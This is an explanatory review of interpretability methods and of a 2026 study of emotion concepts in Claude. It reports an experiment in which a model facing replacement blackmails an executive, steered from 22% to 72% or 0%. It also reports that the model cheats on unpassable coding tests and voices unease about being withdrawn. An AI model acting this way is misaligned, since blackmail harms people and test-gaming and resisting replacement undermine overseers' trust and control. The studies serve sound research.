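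Researchers stimulate a part of the brain to test whether it is enough to produce an effect. *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing* describes patients with electrodes in their brains who looked at a face while researchers either passed a current through an electrode or only pretended to. Twenty-four of the 52 sites tested in the fusiform area, on the underside of the brain, responded selectively to faces. Patients reported distortions in the face only when the current was real, and only at some of the face-selective sites. The researchers call this evidence anecdotal because they had little time and limited equipment. It suggests that these sites influence how people see faces, but showing that a site is enough to produce the perception would require stimulation to make someone see a face where there is none.

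A disturbance is specific if nothing unrelated changes. People with damage to the language areas largely keep their arithmetic, general reasoning and understanding of other minds, so general confusion doesn't explain their trouble with language. Electrical stimulation can be less specific. In a single patient, *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity Induced by Electrical Stimulation* found that a current in one face area made distant areas respond less selectively to faces, even in the other half of the brain. So if a person sees a distorted face when a spot is stimulated, that doesn't prove that spot alone is responsible for perceiving faces.

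### Removing units from language models

*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) tested small language models on matching a word's grammatical gender to an earlier noun. When a noun of the other gender came between the two, removing three of the 1,300 units brought accuracy close to chance.

AlKhamissi and colleagues borrowed a procedure that neuroscientists use to find the language areas of the brain. They gave ten language models 240 sentences and 240 strings of invented words, and ranked every unit by how much more active it was on the sentences. They then ablated the top 1 percent, which in Llama 3 8B would be about 1,300 of 131,072 units. After this, Mistral 7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" when the researchers ablated a random 1 percent instead. Ablating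 just 0.125 percent of units lowered scores on language tests by about 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units.

The models therefore depend on these units, but removing them impairs more than language. A psychologist can give someone with aphasia a sum written in digits, whereas a language model receives every task as text. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units cannot process the question and so fails at every task.

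The damage may also have a simpler explanation. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, point out that some units have activations up to twenty times larger than others in the same layer. Ranking units by difference in activity tends to pick out these units, and setting them to zero puts the model in a state it never normally enters. This might make any model break down, whatever the units stand for. Random units are a poor control because few of them have such large activations.

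The same procedure worked less well for other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues found units specialized in reasoning in only three models, and units specialized in understanding other minds in only four. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the search in 16 larger and newer models and added a stricter control, the units that were least active during the task. Ablating the most active units did no more harm than ablating the least active ones, and on a set of mathematics problems it did significantly less. Ablating units chosen for arithmetic even harmed performance on understanding other minds more than ablating the units chosen for that ability. High activity during a task is therefore a poor guide to which units the model needs for it.

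In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) chose units by their estimated effect on the answer. They wrote pairs of inputs that differ slightly but have different correct answers, such as "the key" and "the keys" before a verb. For each unit, they multiplied the difference in its activation between the two inputs by how much a small change in that activation would shift the answer. They did this for 46 tasks in six models. They then ablated the top 0.1 percent of units for one task, replacing their activations with those from the other input in the pair rather than with zero, and measured accuracy on all the other tasks.

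| Units ablated | Drop in accuracy on similar tasks | Drop on other kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Mathematics, logic and code | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Models without their language units made grammatical mistakes but could largely still reason, while those without their physical reasoning units wrote well-formed sentences with wrong conclusions. This is much closer to aphasia than the general breakdown that AlKhamissi and colleagues saw. Han and colleagues removed a tenth as many units as AlKhamissi's group, chose them differently and used larger models, and any of these could explain the contrast. Their gentler form of ablation is probably not the reason, since they got similar results when they set the units to zero.

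It is less clear that language forms a single unit inside these models. Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for ten tasks in five smaller models. Pairs of circuits for grammar or vocabulary tasks shared a median of 15 percent of their connections, only slightly more than the 11 percent shared when one of the two circuits was for a reasoning or knowledge task. Yet a circuit for one language task did better at other language tasks than at reasoning or knowledge tasks. Hanna and colleagues prefer circuits to ablation because ablation identifies parts a model needs for a task, but not a set of parts that is enough to do it. They test a circuit by disrupting everything outside it and checking that the model can still do the task.

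All these experiments concern broad abilities, which are much coarser than concepts. The social tasks in Han and colleagues' study include inferring that a person will be angry when a colleague takes credit for their work. A unit that contributes to this inference could represent anger, blame, or the fact that the story has two people in it. To show that a feature represents fear, researchers would have to find that removing it damages inferences about fear more than those about anger or disgust.

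### Steering and simple baselines

In the best-known example of steering, from May 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that activated on mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. They held it at ten times its highest normal value. When asked about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. The experiment showed that the feature could affect what the model wrote. It also showed that strong steering is hardly specific, since activating the concept of the bridge should not make the model identify itself as the bridge.

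Later studies measured this trade-off. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested steering on 500 concepts at a time in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. Another language model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

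A response that scores 2, 1 and 2 gets an overall score of 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. A fluent response that repeatedly mentions bridges but ignores the question scores 2, 0 and 2, so its overall score is 0. The researchers chose the steering strength using half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

Asking the model in a prompt to include the concept worked best, followed by finetuning. Features from sparse autoencoders did worse than a direction made by subtracting average activations, the kind of method that produced the "afraid" vector. Part of the problem was the features' labels, which were descriptions written by a language model. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) chose features with the help of labeled examples instead, and those features steered substantially better, though still not quite as well as a prompt.

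Performing worse than a prompt is a serious weakness in a method for controlling a model. It matters less for what a feature represents, because a prompt may work by activating the same feature. The scores for instructions and fluency also test specificity only partly. They would fall if the model stopped answering the question, but not if it answered fluently while its judgments about unrelated things had shifted.

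### When steering works for the wrong reason

Even specific and successful steering does not confirm a feature's label. Suppose a direction labeled "fear" really tracks suspense in fiction. Adding it while the model writes a story produces dark corridors and footsteps, and soon a frightened character, because such scenes usually have one. Researchers would expect this result whether the direction tracked fear or suspense. They could separate the two by steering in a setting where fear occurs without suspense, such as a small child having an injection. Later parts of the model may also supply much of the result, just as a fly given the mouse's *Pax6* gene grows fly eyes because its own genes build them.

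A less obvious possibility is that an intervention works through a pathway that the model normally leaves unused. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate it with a network that takes in a number and returns the same number. For an input *x*, its three hidden units have the values *x*, 0 and *x*, and

output = 2 × unit 2 + unit 3

Unit 1 carries the number but has no effect on the output. Unit 2 could affect the output but is always 0, so the output depends only on unit 3.

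Researchers often test such a network by activation patching, which means copying activations from a run on one input into a run on another. The hidden units are (1, 0, 1) for an input of 1 and (5, 0, 5) for an input of 5. Copying unit 3 from the second run into the first gives (1, 0, 5), and the network returns 5, as expected. Researchers can also copy only the component along the direction (0.707, 0.707, 0), which combines units 1 and 2. The two runs differ by 4 × 0.707 = 2.83 along this direction, and adding 2.83 times the direction to (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1). The network again returns 5, because 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This second patch produces the expected output without changing unit 3, which normally determines the output. Instead, it uses the information in unit 1 to switch on unit 2, which is 0 in both original runs.

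Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2. Given a sentence that first mentions Mary and John together and then breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model predicts "Mary", partly by tracking whether the repeated name came first or second. The researchers searched for a direction carrying this information in a layer that earlier work had found to contribute little. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that copying it changes the answer as much as possible. They then measured how far each intervention reduced the model's preference for the right name, where 100 percent means that the preference disappears:

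| What the researchers copied | Reduction in preference |
|---|---|
| The whole layer | −8% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% |
| The part of that direction connected to the output | 13.5% |
| The part with no connection to the output | 0% |

Copying the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer, but copying one direction within it had a large effect the opposite way. Most of that effect depended on a disconnected part of the direction, which does nothing by itself. In the running list of activations, to which every layer adds its results, a learned direction kept most of its effect without the disconnected part (127.5 percent, compared with 140.7 percent with it). Patching can therefore find real representations as well as misleading ones.

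Makelov and colleagues called the misleading result an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the term and regard such pathways as facts about the network that a good method should reveal. They also argue that the check can reject a genuine representation. In the three-unit network, part of the direction for unit 3 has no effect on the output. When they removed that part, copying raised the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

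That figure depends on leaving the shortened direction at its reduced length. If it is rescaled to length one, it again changes the output to 5. But the remainder of the misleading direction does too, because a network with one output has only one direction that affects that output. The three-unit network is too simple to show whether the check is reliable.

Wu and colleagues also find the evidence from GPT-2 weak, since the learned direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2 percent of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several parts of a model usually contribute to one answer, and that three parts with effects of this size would be enough to change it. The disagreement is partly about words. Both sides accept that the intervention has an effect, but a researcher comparing a feature with a human concept needs to know what the model does on ordinary text, and intervening on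 a pathway the model doesn't use there doesn't show this.

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) spot inflated effects by comparing the effect of each learned direction with the effect of copying the whole state at the same place. They proved that the effects of separate parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole. In a small model judging movie reviews, one learned direction changed the answer three times as much as the whole state did, so the rest of the state must have pushed the answer back by about twice the effect of the whole. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the direction to match a target effect instead of to produce the largest one. A large effect may therefore reflect how researchers found a direction more than how the model uses it.

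Testing an intervention in a single setting is not enough to rule out these problems. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) constructs a network in which an intervention produces an unnatural state that has no visible effect in one context but changes the answer in another. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) adds that in a real network nobody knows in advance which interventions succeed for the right reason. Researchers who steer with emotion vectors face the same uncertainty.

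### Pictures that only a network recognizes

Researchers can avoid unnatural internal states by disturbing the input instead of the network. Two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look the same color to a person. Vision scientists call such stimuli metamers, which reveal the differences a person's visual system ignores.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for networks. They recorded a network's activations for a photograph at one stage of processing, then adjusted the pixels of a random noise image until it produced almost the same activations at that stage. From that stage onwards, the network processes the two pictures alike and gives them the same label.

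If the network discards only information that people also discard, people should recognize the new picture too. Feather and colleagues asked people to sort metamers from ten vision networks into sixteen categories, so guessing would be right about 6 percent of the time. Recognition fell as the researchers matched later stages, and was close to chance at the last ones. Many of these pictures looked like noise. People also became much worse at identifying words in metamers from later stages of two networks trained to recognize speech.

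Some of these networks had ranked first, second and fourth on a benchmark of how well networks predict brain activity, so a network can score high on it without ignoring the same differences as people. Other networks also tended not to recognize the metamers that people could not recognize. Each network had apparently learned to ignore some differences that neither people nor other networks ignore. This limits how much we can infer when separately trained networks are similar on ordinary photographs.

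Labeling a feature "dog" implies that it stands for dogs. If the feature responds just as strongly to a patch of noise, the label fits only within the range of pictures on which researchers usually test it. This limit may not matter in practice if networks never need to classify such strange pictures.

Feather and colleagues tried several changes to the networks. Adversarial training, which also trains the network on pictures altered to fool it, helped most but did not close the gap, according to *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025). Transformers did not solve the problem either. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) matched several networks at once and found that some groups of transformers produced metamers that looked natural but were still hard to recognize.

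The test works in only one direction, because researchers cannot read a person's activations and build a picture to match them. *MAME* describes a search for metamers that uses feedback from human observers, which may help address this limitation.

### Shape against texture

Another way to disturb the input is to make two cues disagree, as the paper label did when CLIP mistook an apple for an iPod. Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People overwhelmingly answered "cat", while standard image networks mostly answered "elephant". On ordinary photographs of cats, shape and texture agree, so both people and networks would have been right.

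Researchers usually summarize the results with a score called shape bias, which *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives as

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

The shape bias formula leaves out answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. Suppose a network classifies 1,000 pictures, and its label matches the shape in 60, the texture in 40 and neither in 900. Its shape bias is 60 percent, the same as that of a network whose label matches the shape in 600 and the texture in 400. The method that adds the texture also sometimes carries over outlines from the object it came from, so a network that answers "elephant" may be responding to part of an elephant's shape rather than its texture.

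Newer models seem closer to people. In 2024 Paul Gavrikov and colleagues reported that models combining vision and language often relied more on shape than the vision networks inside them did, though still less than people. Neither their study nor the research on metamers covers the strongest models of 2026, so the size of the remaining gap is unknown.

### The same disturbance in both systems

Ablation and steering show how a model uses a feature, but researchers must assume what the corresponding disturbance would do to a person. In a cue-conflict test, people and networks see the same picture, whose cues suggest different objects, so researchers can compare their mistakes directly. If both call the picture a cat, they probably rely on the same cue. If they disagree, the disagreement shows which cue one of them is using.

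*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) removed parts of six models that matter for one language and measured how much worse the models then predicted brain activity. The predictions got worse mainly in small, scattered patches of the brain's language network. But the researchers damaged only the models, so the result does not show that a person with an injury to those patches would have trouble with that language.

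Researchers can't remove the same feature from a person and a model, but they can compare which abilities each loses and keeps after damage. The models in Han and colleagues' study lost grammar but kept reasoning, much as people with aphasia do. This is good evidence that models and people separate grammar from reasoning similarly, because damage could have impaired many other combinations of abilities.

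For a concept such as fear, it would be most practical to disturb the text. Researchers could write stories in which the setting suggests the wrong emotion, such as an actor relaxing on the set of a horror film, or a guest terrified by the balloons at a birthday party. They could ask people and a model who is likely to leave the room, then ask the model again with its "fear" feature removed. If the feature stands for fear, the model should now wrongly predict that the guest will stay, but still correctly predict that the actor will.

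## One claim tested on every criterion: emotion concepts in Claude

In April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues published a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that offers nearly every kind of evidence discussed so far. They claim that the model represents emotion concepts, that each representation covers the many situations in which the emotion matters, and that these representations influence what the model does. They use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of expression and behavior that resemble those of a person influenced by an emotion and that depend on the model's emotion concepts.

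The 171 emotion words include near-synonyms such as "afraid", "scared" and "terrified". Claude wrote 1,200 stories for each word, 205,200 in all. The researchers instructed it never to use the emotion word or a direct synonym, and to convey the emotion through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue and circumstances. In one story for "desperate", a man whose rent check has bounced takes his headphones and games console to a pawn shop, chewing the inside of his cheek until he tastes blood. The researchers read ten stories for each of thirty emotions to check that the emotion came across. For most tests, they used the emotion vectors from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

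### New text and changing doses

The researchers ran a large collection of documents and conversations through the model and found that the passages that activated each emotion vector most strongly illustrated that emotion. They also wrote twelve messages that imply an emotion without naming it, such as news of a daughter's first steps or an eviction notice. Just before the model's reply, the vectors generally responded most to the messages that implied their emotions. The "loving" vector responded to all twelve, perhaps because the assistant tends to reply with sympathy.

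A much simpler method can do some of this. A static word vector is a fixed list of numbers for a word, calculated from the words that tend to appear near it. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, averaged the static vectors of all the words in a story, ignoring their order. The original stories are not public, so he used 709 stories about twelve emotions that another model had written under the same instructions. Using these averages, he identified the right emotion for 41 to 51 percent of the stories on new topics. Always choosing the most common emotion would have been right for 11 percent. A story about desperation that avoids the word "desperate" can still mention a bounced check or a pawn shop, so success on these stories does not show that a model is responding to more than vocabulary.

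In another test, Sofroniew and colleagues changed only a number, so vocabulary cannot explain the result as easily. A user says they took Tylenol for back pain, and the fear vector becomes more active as the dose rises to dangerous levels. In a second version, the user feels great, says the pain is gone and asks for help getting more. In the later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active at a dose of 8,000 milligrams than at 1,000. The early layers showed no clear difference, which suggests that the model had to combine the number with the rest of the message. Barenholtz agrees that averaged word vectors cannot test this kind of result.

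In the second Tylenol message, the user is in danger but isn't frightened, and the "terrified" vector still activates. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret this as the model's assessment of the situation, but we'd expect the same activation if the vector represented danger. Testing whether it represents fear or danger requires cases where someone is frightened but safe, like the guest who is terrified of balloons.

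The top examples may also fail to distinguish one kind of fear from another. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the procedure on Gemma 2 27B, a Google model without assistant training, using new stories written by Claude. He looked at the twenty passages that most activated each of sixteen fear-related vectors. The 320 entries on these lists included only 72 distinct activation peaks, and "frightened" and "scared" shared nineteen of their twenty passages. He describes the whole family as behaving like "a single racing-heart detector" on such extreme examples. The passages usually suited the emotion, but for about half of all 171 vectors the most active token was a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a word such as "the".

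### Valence and arousal

Psychologists often describe emotions by their valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how intense they are). Sofroniew and colleagues used principal component analysis to check whether the vectors were arranged similarly. This method finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation. The first axis accounted for 26 percent of the variation and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounted for 15 percent and separated calm, reflective emotions from angry or playful ones.

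They compared these axes with human ratings for the 45 emotions that appeared in both their list and a 1977 study. The first axis correlated with valence at 0.81, and the second with arousal at 0.66. According to Hollowell, 300 people rated 151 emotion terms in the 1977 study.

Sofroniew and colleagues did not find this surprising, and expected that simple word embeddings might have a similar structure. Hollowell's replication allows a check, because he also averaged Gemma's input embeddings, the fixed numbers that the model looks up for each token before any layer runs:

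| Source of the emotion vectors | Correlation with valence | Correlation with arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, input embeddings only | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Gemma, layer 31 of 46 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Claude, about two-thirds of the way through | 0.81 | 0.66 |

The expectation was partly right. Gemma's input embeddings already contained much of the valence structure, and the vectors for "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine similarity of 0.96 before the network had processed anything. Arousal mostly appeared later, but Hollowell does not count the arousal result as a successful replication because it depended on the layer and on the number of emotions. With random sets of 27 emotions instead of all 171, the median correlation fell to 0.43. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that emotions are arranged by valence and arousal, so the general pattern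 does not seem specific to Claude.

Even a perfect match on valence and arousal would be little evidence about fear in particular, since fear and anger are both unpleasant and intense. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, gives pairs of emotions that these two axes do not separate. Fear concerns a present and identified threat, while anxiety concerns a vaguer one in the future. Guilt is about something a person did, and shame is about the person. Claude's vectors for fear and anxiety are close together, as expected, but a test of the concept of fear must also check whether the model separates them where people do, which a comparison of valence and arousal can't show.

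### What post-training changed

Sofroniew and colleagues think the model learned these representations because they help it predict human writing. A frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, and a desperate character makes different choices from a calm one.

Claude then went through post-training, which turns a model that predicts text into an assistant. The researchers applied the same emotion vectors to the model before and after this stage, and the activations correlated at 0.83 on neutral questions and 0.67 on emotionally challenging ones. Because the assistant began with the earlier model's weights, it probably inherited much of this structure.

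Post-training made the model's emotional profile gloomier and less intense. Just before its replies, vectors such as "brooding", "reflective", "vulnerable" and "sad" became more active, while "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful" became less active. The change was much the same for neutral and challenging prompts, with a correlation of 0.90. When the researchers asked both versions how they felt about Anthropic possibly withdrawing them, the version from before post-training wrote that it would accept the decision and had no strong sense of self-preservation. The post-trained version wrote that there was "something unsettling about obsolescence", and its "brooding" vector was much more active. The researchers suggest that training had pushed the assistant away from both flattery and hostility.

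This comparison assumes that each vector means the same thing in both versions, because the researchers did not extract new vectors from the earlier version. Hollowell extracted vectors directly from a Gemma model with no assistant training and found a similar arrangement, which makes the assumption more plausible. But Gemma is a different model from Claude, and a similar overall arrangement does not guarantee that any particular Claude vector kept its meaning. These studies also do not test for arbitrary human quirks, such as classing tomatoes as vegetables, which would be the clearest sign of inheritance from people.

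### One set of vectors for every character

People use one concept of fear for themselves, their friends and characters in novels. Sofroniew and colleagues found something similar when they generated dialogues between two speakers with different emotions. The model used one set of directions for the current speaker's emotion and another, nearly at right angles to the first, for the other speaker's. Both sets worked the same way whether the speakers were a user and an assistant or "Person 1" and "Person 2".

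The vectors respond to whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text. In one test, a user says that a marriage has been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes plans for an anniversary party in the same words. During the description, the early layers hardly differed between the two versions, but in the later layers the "happy" vector remained more active in the "really good" version. The difference was also pronounced just before the reply. In another test, the text described one person as calm and another as upset. When it later referred back to one of them, the vector for that person's emotion became active again.

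Activity just before the reply also predicted the reply's emotional content better than activity at the end of the user's message did, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.59. The vectors therefore seem to connect an interpretation of the conversation to what the model writes next. The researchers found no activity that persistently represented a character's emotion, and they suggest that the model may retrieve this information through attention when needed.

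These results show when the vectors are active, but not which parts of the network produce them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, looked for those parts in a small Llama model from Meta. They instructed it to respond to 480 everyday events in the tone of each of six emotions, including fear, and extracted a direction for each emotion. They then estimated how much each neuron contributed:

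contribution = the neuron's activation × how far its output pushes along the emotion direction

A neuron with an activation of 3 whose output pushes 0.5 units along the fear direction contributes 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The researchers also tested attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention step, by switching them off one at a time and measuring the effect on the emotion direction.

Removing the top two to four neurons in every layer sharply reduced activity along the emotion direction, and removing up to 128 reduced it only a little more. Removing random neurons had almost no effect. Wang and colleagues also assembled a circuit for each emotion. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average overlap between circuits was only 0.056 for neurons but 0.454 for attention heads. The emotions apparently share many of the attention heads, which gather context, but use mostly different neurons. When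 they added to the activity of these circuits, the model replied in the intended tone 99.65 percent of the time without being told to.

This is good evidence about how a model produces an emotional tone, but weaker evidence about a concept, because an actor can sound frightened without working out who in a story would be afraid. The ablation test is also somewhat circular, since the researchers selected neurons that push along a direction and then confirmed that removing them reduced activity along it. The results also varied between models. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, simple steering produced happiness and surprise more than 92 percent of the time, but anger, sadness, fear and disgust less than 5 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that safety training makes Qwen resist negative emotions.

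### Steering preferences and blackmail

To find out whether the vectors influence Claude's preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model every possible pair from a list of 64 activities and asked it to choose one. They summarized its choices as Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

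The researchers then steered the model while it read the descriptions of half the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been evenly matched with another would now win about 77 percent of the time with "blissful" steering and 15 percent with "hostile" steering. The researchers tested 35 vectors. Those whose activation had correlated with higher preferences before steering tended to raise preferences, and the others tended to lower them (r = 0.85).

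Those effects might come only from making an activity seem pleasant or unpleasant. The blackmail experiment is more specific. The model plays an email assistant called Alex at a fictional company. It learns that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognized too often that this was a test. They steered with one vector at a time, at a strength equal to 5 percent of the typical size of the activations:

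| Steering | Rate of blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| More "desperate" | 72% |
| Less "calm" | 66% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% |

Valence, or how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is, cannot explain the pattern alone, because adding "happy" and adding "sad" both reduced blackmail. Adding a little anger increased it, but adding a lot reduced it, because the enraged assistant told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage. Reducing "nervous" also led to more blackmail, with fewer moral reservations in the model's reasoning. These differences resemble familiar human behavior, in which desperate people take risks, furious people plan badly, and nerves can hold someone back.

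Steering might also work partly through word choice. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* describes a proposal that emotional steering changes how often a model refuses requests because the words of a refusal have a characteristic valence and arousal. Another of Sofroniew and colleagues' experiments suggests that word choice is not the whole explanation. They gave Claude programming tasks whose tests it could not pass honestly. It cheated about 5 percent of the time when they steered it strongly away from "desperate" and about 70 percent of the time when they steered it strongly toward "desperate". Yet in the example they describe, the steered model's reasoning showed no clear sign of desperation.

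The usual limits of steering still apply, including that later parts of the network may supply much of the result. The evidence is also uneven across emotions: the most detailed experiments concern "desperate" and "calm", while "afraid" was steered mainly in a test of flattery, where it made the assistant harsher. That test does not show whether removing the "afraid" vector would impair the model's judgments about who is afraid and what they will do.

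### The objection from human emotion

In June 2026 the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross published *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, which challenges the term "functional emotions". They argue that when a person has an emotion, they interpret a situation in light of their concerns, and this reorganizes how they respond. Fear narrows attention to the threat, speeds up decisions, affects what the person remembers and prepares them to escape. These changes are part of being afraid, and they last long enough to shape a whole episode of behavior.

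Goldenberg and Gross accept that Claude interprets situations flexibly, but they doubt that a consistent vector for each emotion is evidence of an emotion. They cite a review of hundreds of brain-imaging studies that found no consistent and specific pattern of active regions for each emotion. In people, the same emotion can involve different brain activity on different occasions. They therefore think the vectors are better described as abstract representations of what emotions mean.

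Part of the contrast comes from the methods. Averaging activations across 1,200 stories always produces a single vector, however much the activations differ from story to story, so finding an "afraid" vector doesn't show that every instance of fear looks the same inside Claude. A brain scan combines the activity of many neurons in each voxel, so it could miss a consistent pattern at a finer scale.

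Goldenberg and Gross's description is close to what the original study claims. Sofroniew and colleagues call the vectors representations of emotion concepts, say that the mechanisms may be quite unlike those of the brain, and make no claim about feeling. The objection therefore doesn't undermine their claim about concepts. The remaining dispute is whether concepts that change behavior should be called "functional emotions". They qualify under Sofroniew and colleagues' definition, which requires only humanlike behavior that depends on those concepts, but not under Goldenberg and Gross's, which requires a reorganization of processing that the study did not demonstrate.

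Goldenberg and Gross go further and say that no such reorganization occurs, because each pass through the network has a fixed structure. The number of layers is fixed, so fear cannot make the model produce a single token in fewer steps, but what the model attends to can change. At every position, the model uses its current activations to calculate how much information to take from each earlier position. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports that a small Llama model gave emotional words in a user's message 1.89 times as much attention per token as the other words. This does not show that an active fear vector narrows attention to threats. Researchers could test that by steering with "afraid" and measuring whether attention moves towards the threatening parts of a message.

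Attention also complicates the requirement that emotions last. Someone who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, because brain activity and chemical signals maintain the state. Claude's "sad" vector may fade during the cheerful sentence and return when the model attends to the news again. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore doubt that persistent activity is the right test for a transformer. This is a fair reply to the claim that an emotion must be continuously active. It does not establish that the model has an emotion, though, because a reader can also turn back a page to check that a character is grieving without grieving in the meantime.

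The blackmail results do not settle the matter either. They look like a change in motivation that lasted through a long chain of reasoning, but the researchers kept steering the model throughout the test, so the persistence came from their steering. Goldenberg and Gross would want to see the system's own representations cause sustained changes in attention, processing speed and responses. They do not require a body or conscious feeling. They think a group of people can have a collective emotion, and that an AI system could in principle have one too.

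### Having the concept of fear and being afraid

A nurse uses her concept of fear when she sees that a patient is afraid of an injection, predicts that he will pull his arm away and finds a way to reassure him. She can do this without being afraid herself. If a fire broke out in the ward and she became afraid, her attention, body and priorities would change, and she would feel something. She could be afraid without thinking about the concept, as a baby or a dog presumably can.

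Most of the evidence from Claude concerns the ability the nurse uses with her patient. The vectors become active for users and fictional characters as well as for the assistant, and the "terrified" vector responds to an overdose even though the user feels wonderful. An active "afraid" vector is therefore not a sign that the model is afraid, just as a reader can understand a ghost story without being afraid. Zare also distinguishes what a state feels like, what it does, and how it relates to other states, and notes that evidence about one does not settle the others.

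Steering makes the distinction less clear. Thinking about desperation does not usually make a person commit blackmail, but strengthening the "desperate" vector made Claude more likely to. This is probably because the vector mainly represents the emotion of whoever is speaking, which during a reply is the assistant. Strengthening it is like telling a novelist that her main character is now desperate, so that she writes desperate acts without being desperate herself. Sofroniew and colleagues accept the comparison with an author but reject the conclusion that the emotions are "just" role-play, because the character answers users and carries out tasks.

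Claude's concept of desperation may also differ from the human one because the same representation appears both to help the model understand other people's desperation and to push the assistant into desperate behavior. People have emotional processes that do not depend on thinking about an emotion. But some psychologists believe that people also use their emotion concepts to construct their emotions. If so, the concept and the emotion are less sharply separated in people too.

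Keeping the two questions apart also changes how to grade the evidence. Zare applies four standards that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed for beliefs in language models. Use, meaning that the representation affects what the model does, is the best supported. Coherence is only partly established, since nobody has systematically tested whether the vectors respond alike to different wordings of the same situation. Uniformity across subjects is not established. Zare thinks the fourth, accuracy, has no direct equivalent for emotions, because an emotion can be appropriate or inappropriate but not true or false. That is reasonable for being afraid, but a concept of fear can be applied correctly or incorrectly. Researchers could therefore measure accuracy by asking people which characters are afraid and checking whether the vector's activity matches their answers.

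The table grades each result as evidence that Claude's emotion vectors match human emotion concepts, not as evidence that Claude has emotions.

| Criterion | Finding | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Activation on new text | The vectors respond to passages and messages that convey the right emotion without naming it | Weak to moderate: averaged word vectors can identify many emotions in similar stories |
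| Activation when only the dose changes | Fear vectors respond more to a dangerous dose in almost identical wording | Moderate: this goes beyond vocabulary but does not separate fear from danger |
| Geometry | The main axes correlate with human ratings of valence (0.81) and arousal (0.66) over 45 emotions | Moderate for the general layout, weak for fear in particular |
| Origin | The model learned from human text, and post-training made its emotional profile gloomier and less intense | Strong for inheritance from the earlier model, indirect for inheritance from people |
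| Connections | The same vectors serve any speaker, follow the relevant emotion and predict the tone of the reply | Moderate for a shared role, very weak for a shared mechanism |
| Perturbation | Steering moved preferences by +212 or −303 Elo points, and blackmail from 22% to 72% or 0% | Strong for an effect on behavior, moderate for the labels "desperate" and "calm", weak for "afraid" |
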